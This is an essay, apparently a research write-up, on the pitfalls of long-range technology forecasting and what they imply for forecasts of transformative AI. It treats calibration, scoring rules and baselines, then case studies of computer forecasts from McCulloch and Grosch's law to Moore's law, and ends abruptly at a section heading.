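# Why long-range technology forecasts fail, and what that means for forecasts of transformative AI

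## What a long-range technology forecast is and how it is judged

Technology forecasting means predicting what machines and methods people will have at some future date, what those machines will be able to do, and how widely people will use them. Governments, armies and firms do it because their projects last so long. A power station or a weapons programme can take a decade or more to plan and build, and whoever approves one has assumed something about the world it will operate in, even if nobody writes the assumption down. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, gave this as their reason for studying the subject at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute. They argued that planners were going to rely on guesses about the next ten to fifty years anyway, so somebody should collect those guesses from experts as systematically as possible.

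A forecast is long-range if it concerns something ten or more years ahead. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) uses the same threshold. A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and the date it is about, so a forecast made in 1964 about the year 2000 has a horizon of 36 years.

Forecasters mostly use one of two methods. In trend extrapolation, they measure a past rate of change and continue it. In expert elicitation, they ask specialists for dates, quantities or probabilities. Gordon and Helmer used expert elicitation. Their 82 respondents, in six panels, answered up to four rounds of questionnaires about two months apart. Before each new round, the organisers told them how the group had answered so far, a procedure known as the Delphi method. For a typical item, the organisers worked out the year by which each expert thought the development had an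 even chance of having happened. The experts disagreed more as the horizon lengthened. Where the median answer was the year 2000, the middle half of the answers ran on average from about 1988 to 2024.

### Transformative AI

The standard definition of transformative AI comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a great deal to judgment, Karnofsky added a longer definition, which any one of these developments would satisfy:

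- AI systems that can do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, where that technology becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems that can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of world wages.
- A technology centred on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

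A machine could meet this definition while lacking many human abilities, so the term is broader than artificial general intelligence (a machine able to perform any intellectual task a human can) or superintelligence (an intellect that far exceeds human performance in nearly every domain).

Most people who read the definition of transformative AI imagine too small a change. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser partly blames talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means a much smaller change. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. The shift that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars.

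Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four published definitions of transformative AI and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Calling AI "transformative" may mean that it will permanently change one important domain, as nuclear weapons changed war, that it will spread through the whole economy, as electricity did, or that it will change civilisation, as the industrial revolution did. So two forecasters can expect the same machines in the same years and still give different dates for transformative AI. Karnofsky's criterion about jobs is probably the easiest of the three to check, but it concerns what AI systems are able to do, and employers' use of them would only partly show that.

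### Ways to be wrong

A technology forecast can be right in one respect and badly wrong in another. Suppose a city's transport office publishes a forecast in 1950 about the trams of 1980.

- Error of direction: the office expects ever longer trams on a few trunk lines, and the city ends up with small trams on many lines.
- Error in the size of the change: the office expects the number of trams to double, and it grows tenfold.
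- Error of timing: the office expects driverless trams by 1960, and the first one runs in 1978.
- Error about use: the office expects trams to carry commuters, and by 1980 they mostly carry parcels.
- Omission: the office never mentions bicycles, which by 1980 take most of the city's commuters to work.

Some of these mistakes are harder to recover from than others. A planner who trusted the date for driverless trams can wait, at some expense, but one who trusted the forecast of long trams has already built the wrong platforms.

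Omission is the hardest of them to count, because anyone who scores an old forecast checks only the statements in it. Gordon and Helmer conceded that their own study could narrow down the dates of things people could already extrapolate from the present, but could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs. A panel could therefore be right about every item on its list and still leave its readers unprepared for a breakthrough it had left out.

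### Calibration and baselines

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often forecasts come true. Suppose a forecaster makes ten forecasts, each with 90% confidence, and five come true. With good calibration, about nine would have. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because if each forecast had an independent 90% chance of coming true, five or fewer would do so in only about one in 600 sets of ten. If the forecaster had stated 50% confidence in each, five out of ten would be a perfect match. As Muehlhauser points out, the number of hits alone is not enough to judge a forecaster.

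The Brier score measures this as the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For each of the five hits at 90%, the gap is 0.1, which squares to 0.01. For each of the five misses, the gap is 0.9, which squares to 0.81. The average is 0.41. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

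Good calibration is not enough, however, because it is easy to achieve. Anyone can be well calibrated by predicting with 50% confidence that a fair coin will land heads. Forecasters can also be right often by making only safe predictions, such as that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. Forecasts therefore need to be compared with a baseline, a simple method whose results show how hard the question was. The baseline might be a prediction of no change, a continuation of the trend, or a poll of educated non-specialists. If a question has a fixed set of answers, the baseline can be random guessing. The psychologist Philip Tetlock compared political experts with a "dart-throwing chimp", which would be right half the time on a question with two possible answers and a third of the time on a question with three.

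A 1972 forecast, which Muehlhauser lists among the old forecasts precise enough to judge, put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by the year 2000. The annual average measured at Mauna Loa in Hawaii was 369.7 in 2000 and first exceeded 380 in 2006, according to the United States agency for the oceans and atmosphere (NOAA, 2024). The forecast was therefore about ten parts per million too high, or six years too early.

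The average for 1971, the last full year before the forecast, was 326.3 parts per million, so a baseline forecast of no change would have missed by 43. A second baseline, a straight line through the averages for 1959 and 1971, reaches about 351 in 2000, a miss of 18. The forecaster was also wrong, but by clearly less than either baseline.

### Why past forecasts teach less than one would hope

We can check that forecast because it named a quantity and a year, and because somebody kept measuring the quantity. Muehlhauser looked for large collections of long-range forecasts that could be checked the same way, and found seven reasons why we can learn so little from them.

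The first is vague wording. One of his examples, from 1964, is that reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can mark it right or wrong, because nobody specified how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. The item comes from Gordon and Helmer's RAND study, which asked experts for the date by which they saw an even chance of this happening. A quarter of them gave a date before 1972 and a quarter gave one after 1988, with the median at 1975. The later list presents this spread of opinions as a prediction.

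Gordon and Helmer thought that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, but argued that exact, legalistic phrasing would have put respondents off. One item was a machine that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150. Before the last round, they added a note that comprehending meant only being able to respond to printed questions. The median date then moved from 1995 to 1990, and the upper end of the middle half of answers dropped from 2025 to 2000. This suggests how much a forecast date can depend on a definition, though some of the change may be due to the experts having seen one another's answers between rounds.

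Even a precisely worded forecast can't be checked if the data are missing. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. Researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

Most forecasters either didn't state their confidence or expressed it in words like "possibly" and "likely", which different readers take to mean very different probabilities. In the RAND study, however, some panels gave both the year by which they thought an event had an even chance and the year by which they were 90% sure of it. The second date was typically 1.8 times as far off. At that ratio, an event with an even chance of happening within 20 years would be 90% likely within 36. Forecasts in this form can be tested for calibration once enough of the years have passed.

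Baselines are usually missing too. Researchers can seldom reconstruct what educated non-specialists would have answered in 1964, and few technologies have a series of measurements like the one from Mauna Loa.

Forecasters have little reason to be careful if they expect no one to check their forecasts, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check them. Some studies that did plan a check used a scoring rule that fails to reward honesty. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely then expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%, and so does better by exaggerating. The Brier score squares the difference, which makes the expected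 penalties 0.21 and 0.30, so the forecaster does better by saying 70%.

The evidence about causes is also poor. If one group of forecasters beats another, the reason might be that it had a better method, better members or easier questions, and it is very hard to tell which without random assignment.

The last problem is relevance. Tetlock's studies avoid most of these faults, but most questions in his forecasting tournament, the Good Judgment Project, had horizons of one to six months. His earlier study of political experts included horizons of up to 25 years. When he published it in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due, though he and colleagues reported further results in 2023. The questions were also about matters such as whether a party would keep its majority or whether a country's growth would speed up. Unlike questions about a machine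 that nobody has built yet, they came with possible answers set in advance and usually with a past frequency to start from.

Muehlhauser found that the record, as people have kept it, is hardly enough to tell whether long-range forecasting succeeds or fails. Scoring only the forecasts that can be scored can also mislead, because they tend to concern quantities with official statistics, such as population or fuel economy, which probably change more slowly and predictably than inventions do.

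### Lists of famous mistakes

Most arguments about long-range forecasting ignore these difficulties and rely on anecdotes. Writers quote a few absurd predictions to show that it is hopeless, or a few prophetic ones to show that it is feasible. Such collections can't be used to estimate an error rate, because the compiler chose each item for how it turned out and did not count the rest. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who made a thousand forecasts at 95% confidence would be wrong about fifty times, which is enough to fill a collection of failures. A single case can't establish an error rate either, but it is more useful when the original document survives with its reasoning, because one can then look for the step that went wrong.

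Many of the quotations are also false. The best known is attributed to Charles Duell, the United States commissioner of patents, who supposedly said in 1899 that everything that can be invented has been invented. Sass (1989), in *A Patently False Patent Myth*, traced how the line spread. A company printed it in full-page advertisements in 1985, and when asked for the source, its advertising manager named two books of bad predictions, from 1981 and 1984. The 1984 book cited the 1981 book, which cited nothing. In his real report for 1899, Duell counted 25,527 patents, about 3,000 more than the year before, and asked Congress to help improve the patent system. Many researchers have since looked for the quotation, but O'Toole (2023), in *Anecdote Origin*, reports that none has found significant evidence for it. People also still misquote a 1949 line about the weight of future computers.

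## Why experts expected a few large computers, 1945 to 1967

The 1949 line about weight compares future computers with ENIAC, an electronic calculator that University of Pennsylvania engineers completed for the United States Army just after the Second World War. Much of the speculation about computers in those years started from ENIAC or something like it, since there was little else to start from. ENIAC filled a large room and used vacuum tubes as switches. These are glass tubes in which a heated electrode gives off electrons, and the heater needs power even when the tube is idle. According to McGill University's *Basic Computer Notions Computer trends*, ENIAC had 19,000 tubes, weighed 30 tons and drew about 190 kilowatts, or about ten watts per tube.

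### Ten billion tubes

In 1949 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch used ENIAC to show how far engineers were from matching the brain. He treated each nerve cell as a relay, a switch that either sends a pulse or does not. He estimated that a human brain had about ten billion of them, while ENIAC had no more than a flatworm. He wrote that a vacuum-tube computer with as many relays as a person would not fit into a large building, and would need Niagara Falls to power it and the Niagara River to cool it.

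McCulloch gave no working, but his estimate is easy to check. Ten billion tubes at ten watts each need 100 billion watts, or 100 gigawatts. The Niagara River carries roughly 6,000 cubic metres of water a second and drops about 50 metres at the falls, which releases about 3 gigawatts. McCulloch therefore underestimated the power needed, which would have taken about thirty Niagaras to supply. He was more accurate about cooling, because 100 gigawatts of heat would warm the river by only about four degrees Celsius.

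He put the brain's power consumption at 2.4 watts. This is a conversion error, since the figure he worked from, a quarter of a kilocalorie per minute, is about 17 watts, but the gap between brain and machine is so wide that the error hardly matters.

Reliability was just as bad. McCulloch reported the mathematician John von Neumann's view that a machine with a few thousand tubes could tolerate one malfunction every four hours. At the same failure rate per tube, a machine with ten billion tubes would malfunction more than a hundred times a second.

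One can object that McCulloch counted switches and left out speed. By his own figures, a tube worked about a thousand times as fast as a nerve cell, so ten million tubes could in principle have taken turns doing the work of ten billion cells, provided the machine could store the state of every cell between turns. The machine would have used about 100 megawatts, which Niagara could easily have supplied, but no memory in 1949 was anywhere near large enough.

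McCulloch's calculation was sound for machines built from vacuum tubes, and he knew it depended on them. He wrote that engineers could not hope to compete with nature "until cathode, grid, and plate can be printed on plastic" with films one molecule thick between them, and he found the most exciting parallel to nerve cells in the transistor, then about a year old. Anyone who remembers only his mention of Niagara will mistake this limit on tubes for a limit on computers. A phone's processor now has more than ten billion transistors and runs on a few watts.

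### From thirty tons to one and a half

People usually misquote a line from Popular Mechanics' *Brains That Click* (1949) as a prediction that computers may one day weigh no more than 1.5 tons. The article was about giant calculators that cost up to $750,000 and weighed as much as 100 tons. The Centre for Computing History's *Computers in the future may weigh no more than 1.5 tons* gives the full sentence, which compares ENIAC, which had 18,000 tubes and weighed 30 tons, with later machines that "may have only 1,000 vacuum tubes and weigh only 1.5 tons".

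The writer was therefore forecasting that computers would shrink by a factor of twenty. The direction was right, but the predicted change was far too small. The writer probably estimated the future computer's weight from its number of tubes. In American tons of 2,000 pounds, ENIAC weighed about 3.3 pounds per tube, and the future computer would weigh 3 pounds per tube. The writer expected engineers to use fewer tubes, and barely considered that they might replace the tube with something lighter.

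The sentence is also too vague to be proved wrong, because it uses "may" and gives no date. The Centre for Computing History calls it perfectly rational for its time. That seems fair, although McCulloch had already identified the part that would have to change that same year.

### How many computers would anyone need?

A second group of quotations is about how many computers the world would need. In the most famous, Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for maybe five. As with Duell's remark about patents, nobody has found a record of it from the time.

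*Computer* (Grosch, 1991), the memoir of Herbert Grosch, one of the first scientists IBM hired, is better evidence of how Watson thought about large calculators. In January 1948 Watson inspected the company's new SSEC, a calculator with some 12,000 tubes and 20,000 relays behind plate glass in a former shoe shop in Manhattan. As Grosch remembered it, Watson expected universities and the government to benefit, and hoped that people from other countries would visit and perhaps use the machine. Later that year Watson told an inventor to build terminals and connect them to a big calculator on a lower floor. Grosch wrote this some forty years afterwards and admitted to aiming for a picture "somewhat larger and much clearer than life", so the exact words are doubtful. But his recollections suggest that Watson saw a giant calculator as a scientific facility that people would come to.

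In the British version of the story, Douglas Hartree, a mathematical physicist at Cambridge, supposedly said that three machines then under construction could do all the calculations the country would ever need. This is hearsay, though plausible. It comes from Vivian Bowden, who spoke to Hartree while trying to sell computers for the Manchester firm Ferranti and published the story about two decades later.

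Howard Aiken designed the Harvard Mark I, a giant calculator that IBM built in 1944. In popular versions of the story, he thought that perhaps a dozen computers would be enough for the whole world, or six, or two or three. *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation* (Cohen, 1998) confirmed from documentary evidence that Aiken did once say that one or two would suffice. But he was talking about one special kind of use, not everything the United States might want to compute.

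So the record contains one real remark that people have exaggerated, one recollection and one probable invention, but the doubts about demand were real. An interviewee for WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, gave several reasons for them. Computers needed far more space, power and air conditioning than any office was used to providing. Programming one took both advanced mathematics and a detailed knowledge of the problem, and few people had both. The scientists who built computers were used to equipment such as wind tunnels and atom smashers, and a country needs only a few of those. They also thought that computers suited a narrow class of mathematical problems, and that punched-card machines were good enough for accounts.

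The machines' speed made demand for them look even smaller. The interviewee estimated that ENIAC could have done in one week what all the human computing offices in the United States together did in about six months. If the country needed only as much calculation as those offices were doing, a single ENIAC could have done a year's worth in about two weeks and stood idle the rest of the year.

That estimate misjudged how computers would be used. It counted only the work people already paid for at the price of human labour, and assumed the amount of work would not grow when the price collapsed. *The Computers of Tomorrow* (Greenberger, 1964) described how quickly this proved wrong. Until 1954 computers had done almost nothing but scientific calculation. That year General Electric began using a UNIVAC, an early commercial computer, for business at its Louisville plant, and payroll, inventory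 and customer accounts soon followed. Ten years later the United States probably had more than 20,000 computers.

### Grosch's law

By the 1960s, it was clear that there would be more than a few computers. Many informed people still expected computing to become concentrated in a few very large machines, and they had a better argument than the sceptics of the 1940s.

The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) reproduces a 1953 passage in which Grosch argued that faster computers calculate more cheaply. He wrote that a multiplication on a desk calculator cost about four cents, while a big computer could do a million in an hour for $400, or 25 for a cent. He believed there was a fundamental rule, which he named after himself, "giving added economy only as the square root of the increase in speed". Under this rule, a computer had to be a hundred times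 as fast to calculate ten times as cheaply.

Most people know the rule in a different form, in which a computer's performance rises with the square of its cost. The two are equivalent. If C is the cost of an hour on the machine, P the number of operations it performs in that hour and k a constant, then

P = k × C²

and a single operation costs

C / P = 1 / (k × C).

A machine that costs ten times as much per hour therefore does a hundred times the work, at a tenth of the price per operation. Grosch's own example fits this rule. Multiplications cost a hundredth as much on the big computer as on the desk calculator, so the computer should have been 10,000 times as fast. The desk calculator would then have done 100 multiplications an hour, or one every 36 seconds, which is a believable pace for a person who has to write down the results.

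The formula implied that firms could save a lot of money by sharing a computer. Suppose a hundred firms each rent a small machine for $1,000 a month. One machine with the power of all hundred would rent for only ten times as much, $10,000 a month, so each firm's share would fall to $100. If 10,000 firms shared one machine with their combined power, each would pay $10. The formula put no limit on the size at which sharing saved money, so taken literally, it implied that the cheapest arrangement was a single computer for everybody.

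The formula compares only machines on sale at the same time. Computing also became cheaper over time, which The Shape of Code distinguishes from any advantage of size. This fall in price appears in the formula as a rise in k.

### Testing the law

For years people quoted Grosch's law, and joked about it, without much data. In 1962 a writer in the trade magazine *Datamation* proposed to repeal it and replace its square with a square root. Kenneth Knight, of Stanford's business school, made the first serious test in *Changes in Computer Performance* (1966). He studied 225 general-purpose computers introduced between 1944 and 1963, and estimated how many operations each performed per second and how many seconds of its time a dollar would rent.

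Knight calculated the power of each machine from its hardware: the speed of its arithmetic, the time it spent waiting for input and output, and the size of its memory. He analysed about 15 million operations from scientific work and over a million from commercial work to find out how often programs add, multiply or divide. He had no way to measure how much memory was worth, so he relied on the opinions of 43 engineers, programmers and other knowledgeable people. He then fitted lines through the machines of each period, leaving out those that fell clearly short of the standard of their time.

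Under the law, the exponent in the formula is 2. Knight's lines for 1950 to 1962 had exponents of 1.9 for scientific work and 2.2 for commercial work, and he said the law held.

The first of his two warnings was that the result might be an artefact of how makers set prices. They found it hard to decide what to charge, and everyone in the industry knew Grosch's law. If makers set rents to match the law, rental data would confirm it regardless of what the machines cost to build. Grosch later said he had meant the law as a way to price computing services.

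Knight also warned that the law failed for the very largest machines. He named the computers of the SAGE air-defence system, the Univac LARC and IBM's Stretch. By his figures, Stretch rented for 9.4 times as much as the IBM 7074, also released in 1961, and had 8.9 times its power for scientific work. Under Grosch's law it should have had 88 times the power. Knight did not want readers to rely on his figures for any single machine, but he was firm that there is a limit to the size and speed engineers can reach at any given time, and that each further bit of power becomes very expensive close to it. The most powerful computer anyone could build would therefore not be the most economical. This ruled out the absurd conclusion that one computer should serve everybody, but it still left a strong case for machines much larger than most firms could keep busy.

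Knight repeated the exercise for newer machines in *Evolving Computer Performance 1963-1967* (1968). He again headed his result "Grosch's law upheld", and found that the advantage of large machines had grown beyond the square. For computers introduced from 1962 to 1966, his coefficients imply an exponent of about 3.1 for scientific work and 2.5 for commercial work (the article prints the two the other way round). Some later summaries say the law failed this second test, which is true only in the sense that the exponent was higher than 2, and this favoured large machines even more than the law predicted.

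The claim that the law failed probably goes back to The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016). It reanalyzed Knight's data with modern statistical methods and concluded that the law had broken down by 1963, if it ever held for scientific work. Yet every exponent in the reanalysis is above 2.

| Machines introduced | Kind of work | Original exponent | Exponent in the reanalysis |
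|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 to about 1962 | Scientific | 1.9 | 3.56 |
| 1950 to about 1962 | Commercial | 2.2 | 2.38 |
| About 1962 to 1967 | Both kinds | 2.5 and 3.1 | about 2.85 and 2.94 |

The gap in the first row is so large that one of the two analysts must have made a big mistake, as The Shape of Code concedes. All these exponents may also be too high, because random errors in the estimates of computing power make the fitted line too flat and exaggerate the advantage of size. Knight's estimates surely contained such errors.

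Prices are the other difficulty. In Knight's table, the Model 75 of IBM's System/360 family rents for about six times as much as the Model 30 and has nearly 450 times the power for scientific work, while the square law predicts 38 times. IBM set both prices, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from engineering and how much from pricing decisions.

Customers still paid the list price, however it was set. On the evidence available in 1967, a large computer gave far more calculation for the money than a small one. Those who expected computing to concentrate in a few large machines had read the best available data correctly.

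### The computer as a power station

Few customers had enough work for a large machine, but time-sharing appeared to solve this problem. One computer could switch among many people at terminals so quickly that each could use it as if alone, and the terminals could be anywhere with a telephone line. Combined with Grosch's law, which gave customers a reason to share a big computer, time-sharing suggested a computer utility, a company that would sell calculation over wires as a power company sells electricity.

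Greenberger, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued in the *Atlantic* magazine in May 1964 that computing resembled electricity. Both could serve almost any purpose, and computers had become reliable enough for people to depend on them. The price was attractive too, since the three cents that would keep a large light bulb burning all night would also buy about 30,000 additions on a large computer.

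Greenberger acknowledged that computing differed from electricity in several ways. A power company can sell electricity in tiny amounts at no extra cost, but in time-sharing experiments, supervising many users and moving their programs in and out of memory could multiply the cost of computing several times. Long jobs suffered badly when the system was busy. Using a computer was also more complicated than flipping a switch. Electrical appliances had their functions built in, while a computer did nearly everything itself and used its terminals for little more than input and output. Electricity flows one way, whereas a person at a terminal guides the calculation as it runs. Greenberger thought that these difficulties did not "kill the dream" and that better machines would reduce most of them.

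He was less sure what sort of industry would result. A utility would need a great deal of capital for equipment, and writing and maintaining its huge body of programs would be even more troublesome. That might justify a regulated monopoly. If the government left the business to private companies, one or two giants would probably dominate it.

In November 1966 the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees American telephone companies, announced an inquiry into how far computing and communications depended on each other and whether it should regulate the combination. *Economies of Scale in Computer Use* (Selwyn, 1970), an MIT doctoral thesis, set out the economic question. If one large supplier can always produce more cheaply than several small ones, competition will end in monopoly, as John Stuart Mill observed of London's gas and water in 1848. Governments usually respond by granting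 the monopoly and limiting its profits. Whether that was right for computing depended on whether Grosch's law, or something like it, was true.

Companies were already building computer centres. In an advertisement in *Information*, Scientific American's September 1966 issue on computing, the telephone and electronics company ITT described a centre in New Jersey that it had linked to satellite stations all over Greater New York. ITT had a second centre in Los Angeles and another under way in London, and promised more "throughout the country and abroad".

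The management writer Peter Drucker made the boldest statement in *The Manager and the Moron* (1967): "The computer is to information what the electric power station is to electricity." He predicted that in twenty years a typical large company would be about as likely to own a computer as it was in 1967 to own a steam-generating plant. Steel mills had their own generators because they used so much power, and he thought an institution like MIT might have its own computer because it used so much computing. He expected most other universities to plug into a shared system.

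### Where the comparison failed

Selwyn found that, even as Drucker wrote, the overwhelming majority of installed computers were fairly small, contrary to the argument for large ones. This puzzled him because large installations had an even greater advantage once he added staff and other running costs to the rent. He examined nearly 10,000 computers in manufacturing firms and concluded that the firms did act as if larger computers saved money. He even thought the ideal computer might be larger than any on the market.

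Selwyn attributed the use of small machines to what he called barriers to sharing. Firms wanted control of their own computer, and converting their programs to run on someone else's was expensive. Sharing also added costs, including communication lines, extra software and administration. He advised the government to remove what barriers it could, but he recognized that a computer utility would be economical only if it saved more than sharing cost.

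That condition became harder to meet each year because the price of computation was falling steadily, whereas electricity rates had been stable for over twenty years. Greenberger had noticed this difference and counted it in favour of computing. Knight found that, for a given rent, the computing power available for scientific work rose by an average of 81% a year between 1950 and 1962.

If Grosch's law is exactly true and k grows at that rate, the rent for a fixed amount of computing falls by about a quarter each year, and by a factor of about nineteen in ten years. A firm that needed a $20,000-a-month machine in 1952 could do the same work in 1962 on one that cost about $1,000 a month. In either year, joining a large shared system might save the firm nine tenths of its bill. That was $18,000 a month in 1952, enough to justify a good deal of inconvenience, but only about $900 in 1962. The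 lines, the delays and the loss of control had not shrunk by the same factor. So the case for sharing could collapse even if Grosch's law remained exactly true. Nothing similar had happened with electricity, because the price of a small private generator never fell in this way.

A firm whose demand for computing grew as fast as the price fell would still have had reason to share a computer, and many firms' demand did grow. The calculation shows only that economies of scale alone could not settle whether firms would share. Drucker nearly saw this. In the same article he wrote that an hour of computer time cost at least several hundred dollars, and that he had seen forecasts of about a dollar for 1973. He concluded that information would become cheap, but did not ask why a large company would bother to share something that cost a dollar an hour.

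By 1987, when the twenty years of Drucker's forecast ended, the advantage of size had disappeared as well. Mendelson (1987), in *Economies of scale in computing*, compared the prices and performance of the computers then on sale and found no economies of scale, since twice the money bought about twice the computing. Large companies had by then filled their offices with personal computers. Drucker was wrong about the direction of change, and a manager who had followed his advice would have prepared for the wrong kind of machine.

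### The services that came anyway

Greenberger thought that by 2000 an interactive computer service might be as commonplace as the telephone was in 1964. He listed what people would do with it. A shopper would put a card into a terminal, and a central computer would check the balance and record the sale. People would order from catalogues at home and consult libraries from their desks. Insurers would calculate a policy for each customer instead of selling a few standard ones. A computer would match buyers and sellers of shares, in effect giving every investor a seat on the exchange. Engineers would design and publishers would edit at consoles.

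Most of this is now ordinary, and much of it was common by 2000, when about half of American adults used the internet. Card payments, home shopping, online libraries, computer-aided design and share dealing from home all arrived more or less as Greenberger described them. Other items came later or only in part. Cash use has declined but not vanished, and the New York Stock Exchange still had its floor specialists at the end of the century, although Greenberger's sources thought them unnecessary. His most ambitious idea, that data from the utility would feed directly into mechanisms for regulating the economy, has not happened.

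By 2000, thousands of companies ran these services on their own machines, and the customer's "terminal" was usually a complete computer. The expected industry, with a regulated monopoly or two giant companies doing everyone's calculations, had not appeared. Greenberger had praised the engineer Vannevar Bush for predicting in 1945 what computers would do, though Bush did not foresee how engineers would build them. Greenberger's own forecast was similarly right about what computers would do but wrong about how the services would be supplied.

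The return of rented computing only partly supports the argument that he was merely early. Most customers of the 1960s rented computer time, their successors bought personal computers, and cloud services have since brought back rental by the second, as The Shape of Code remarks. A few very large firms own much of that capacity, in data centres that now also run AI. But these centres do not depend on Grosch's law. Their operators combine many microprocessors and, according to The Shape of Code, save money through bulk discounts and by spreading fixed costs over many systems. A typical large company now rents computing from such a centre but still owns a computer for nearly everyone in the office.

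## Who forecast small computers, and what they missed

While Greenberger and Drucker were describing the computer utility, people who worked with electronic components were forecasting that computers would become small and cheap. By the mid-1960s engineers had been shrinking circuits for several years, so these forecasters had a trend to measure, which McCulloch had lacked in 1949.

### Moore's line

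In 1965 *Electronics* magazine asked Gordon Moore, head of research at the transistor maker Fairchild Semiconductor, what would happen to electronic components over the next ten years. Moore answered in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that the future of electronics lay in the integrated circuit, a piece of silicon on which a manufacturer forms many components together instead of wiring up separate ones.

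Many customers doubted integrated circuits. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, recalled that they then cost much more than the same circuits built from separate parts. Critics also thought that almost none would work, because only 10 to 20% of the transistors on a typical wafer (the silicon disc that is cut into chips) were good. If each transistor has a 20% chance of working, an eight-transistor circuit will work only about once in 400,000 tries. But that calculation assumes that the failure rate is fixed and that failures are independent. By 1965, Moore reported, manufacturers were getting about the same share of good integrated circuits as of good single transistors.

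Moore's own argument was about cost. A piece of silicon and its package cost about the same however many components they hold, so adding components makes each one cheaper. But past a certain point, so many chips contain a defect that the cost per working component rises again. Suppose a chip costs $10 to make. With 10 components and no failures, each component costs $1. With 50 components and 80% of the chips working, each costs 25 cents. With 200 components and only 10% working, each costs 50 cents. Fifty is the cheapest of the three, and Moore estimated that the best size in 1965 was also about 50. He expected better manufacturing to raise it to about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965.

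Moore forecast 65,000 components per chip for 1975 by extending a line. The line was based on just five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*. It began with a single transistor in 1959 and reached about 64 components in 1965, close to the number on a chip in Fairchild's laboratory. The count had doubled six times in six years, and Moore extended the line by ten more doublings. The same line gives about 2,000 components for 1970, twice the figure he took from his cost curves. He later said he had not expected much precision.

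Moore based his ten-year forecast on only five data points, but he also checked that the result was physically possible. Engineers could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, which allows 250,000 per square inch, so 65,000 would fit on about a quarter of a square inch. He also concluded that so many components would not overheat. The forecast required a great deal of engineering but no new science.

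Other people in the industry had the same information and made less consistent forecasts. At a 1964 conference, Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments predicted that in about ten years the industry would make 750 million logic gates a year (a gate is a small circuit that performs one logical step). Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 gates on a single wafer, and Lester Hogan of Motorola predicted that a finished wafer would cost $10. Moore later combined the three predictions and found that the whole industry would have needed 3,000 wafers a year, at a total cost of $30,000. At the time of the conference, he had found Haggerty perceptive and Knowles ridiculous, but Knowles and Hogan turned out to be about right, and Haggerty's figure was far too low. Haggerty had probably underestimated how much more customers would use once the price collapsed, as people had with ENIAC.

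Moore was much less definite about what kind of computer the chips would go into. He predicted "home computers—or at least terminals connected to a central computer", and saw the most potential in large systems, such as telephone exchanges and more powerful computers. These predictions were compatible with a belief in the computer utility.

### Moore's own check

By 1975 Moore was at Intel, a chip maker he had co-founded. *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) reported that the number of components on the most complex chips had roughly doubled every year. The leading example was a memory chip with about 32,000 components, according to *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995). After a 500-fold increase, the count was one doubling, or one year, short of the forecast of 65,000.

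The check slightly favored Moore's forecast. He had forecast the number of components per chip at which each component would cost least, but he tested this against the most complex chip on the market, assuming the two numbers were close. That chip was also unusual. It was a charge-coupled device (CCD), in which the storage cells lie side by side with no wasted space. Microprocessors that year had only around 5,000 transistors.

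Moore then worked out where the growth had come from. Since 1959 the area of the largest chips had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines allowed about 32 times as many components in the same area, which together account for a 640-fold increase. Sixteen annual doublings multiply the number of components by about 65,000, which leaves a factor of about 100. Moore attributed this to "cleverness", mostly ways of removing unused space between components. The CCD had no unused space to remove, so he expected this source of growth to run out and the doubling time to lengthen from one year to about two.

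Moore correctly predicted that growth would slow, but he expected the slowdown to start in about 1980, which was too late. "I knew too much," he wrote in 2006. Intel was developing CCD memories with 4 and 16 times the capacity, and he expected them to keep the old pace going for another few years. Then engineers discovered that stray particles from a chip's packaging could erase stored bits. CCDs were especially vulnerable, so Intel dropped the new memories, and growth slowed immediately. Moore had assumed five more years of doubling every year instead of every two years. This added two and a half doublings, so his line for the 1980s was almost six times too high.

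Many people quote Moore's law with a doubling time of 18 months. In an interview reproduced in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, Moore denied ever giving that figure and traced it to an Intel colleague, Dave House, who was talking about computer performance.

The first ten years are the best test of the forecast, because companies later learned of Moore's law and worked to keep up with it. Moore described how manufacturers noticed that a new generation of chips arrived every three years, and moved to a two-year cycle to get ahead of their competitors. Success after that is partly evidence that an industry can coordinate around a forecast. Moore's method failed on a closely related quantity, the size of wafers. In 1975 he remarked that wafers had grown about as fast as chips and would probably continue to grow. Extending that trend to 2000 gives a wafer 57 inches across, but the largest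 in use when he later looked back were about 12 inches.

### Ware's computers of 1975

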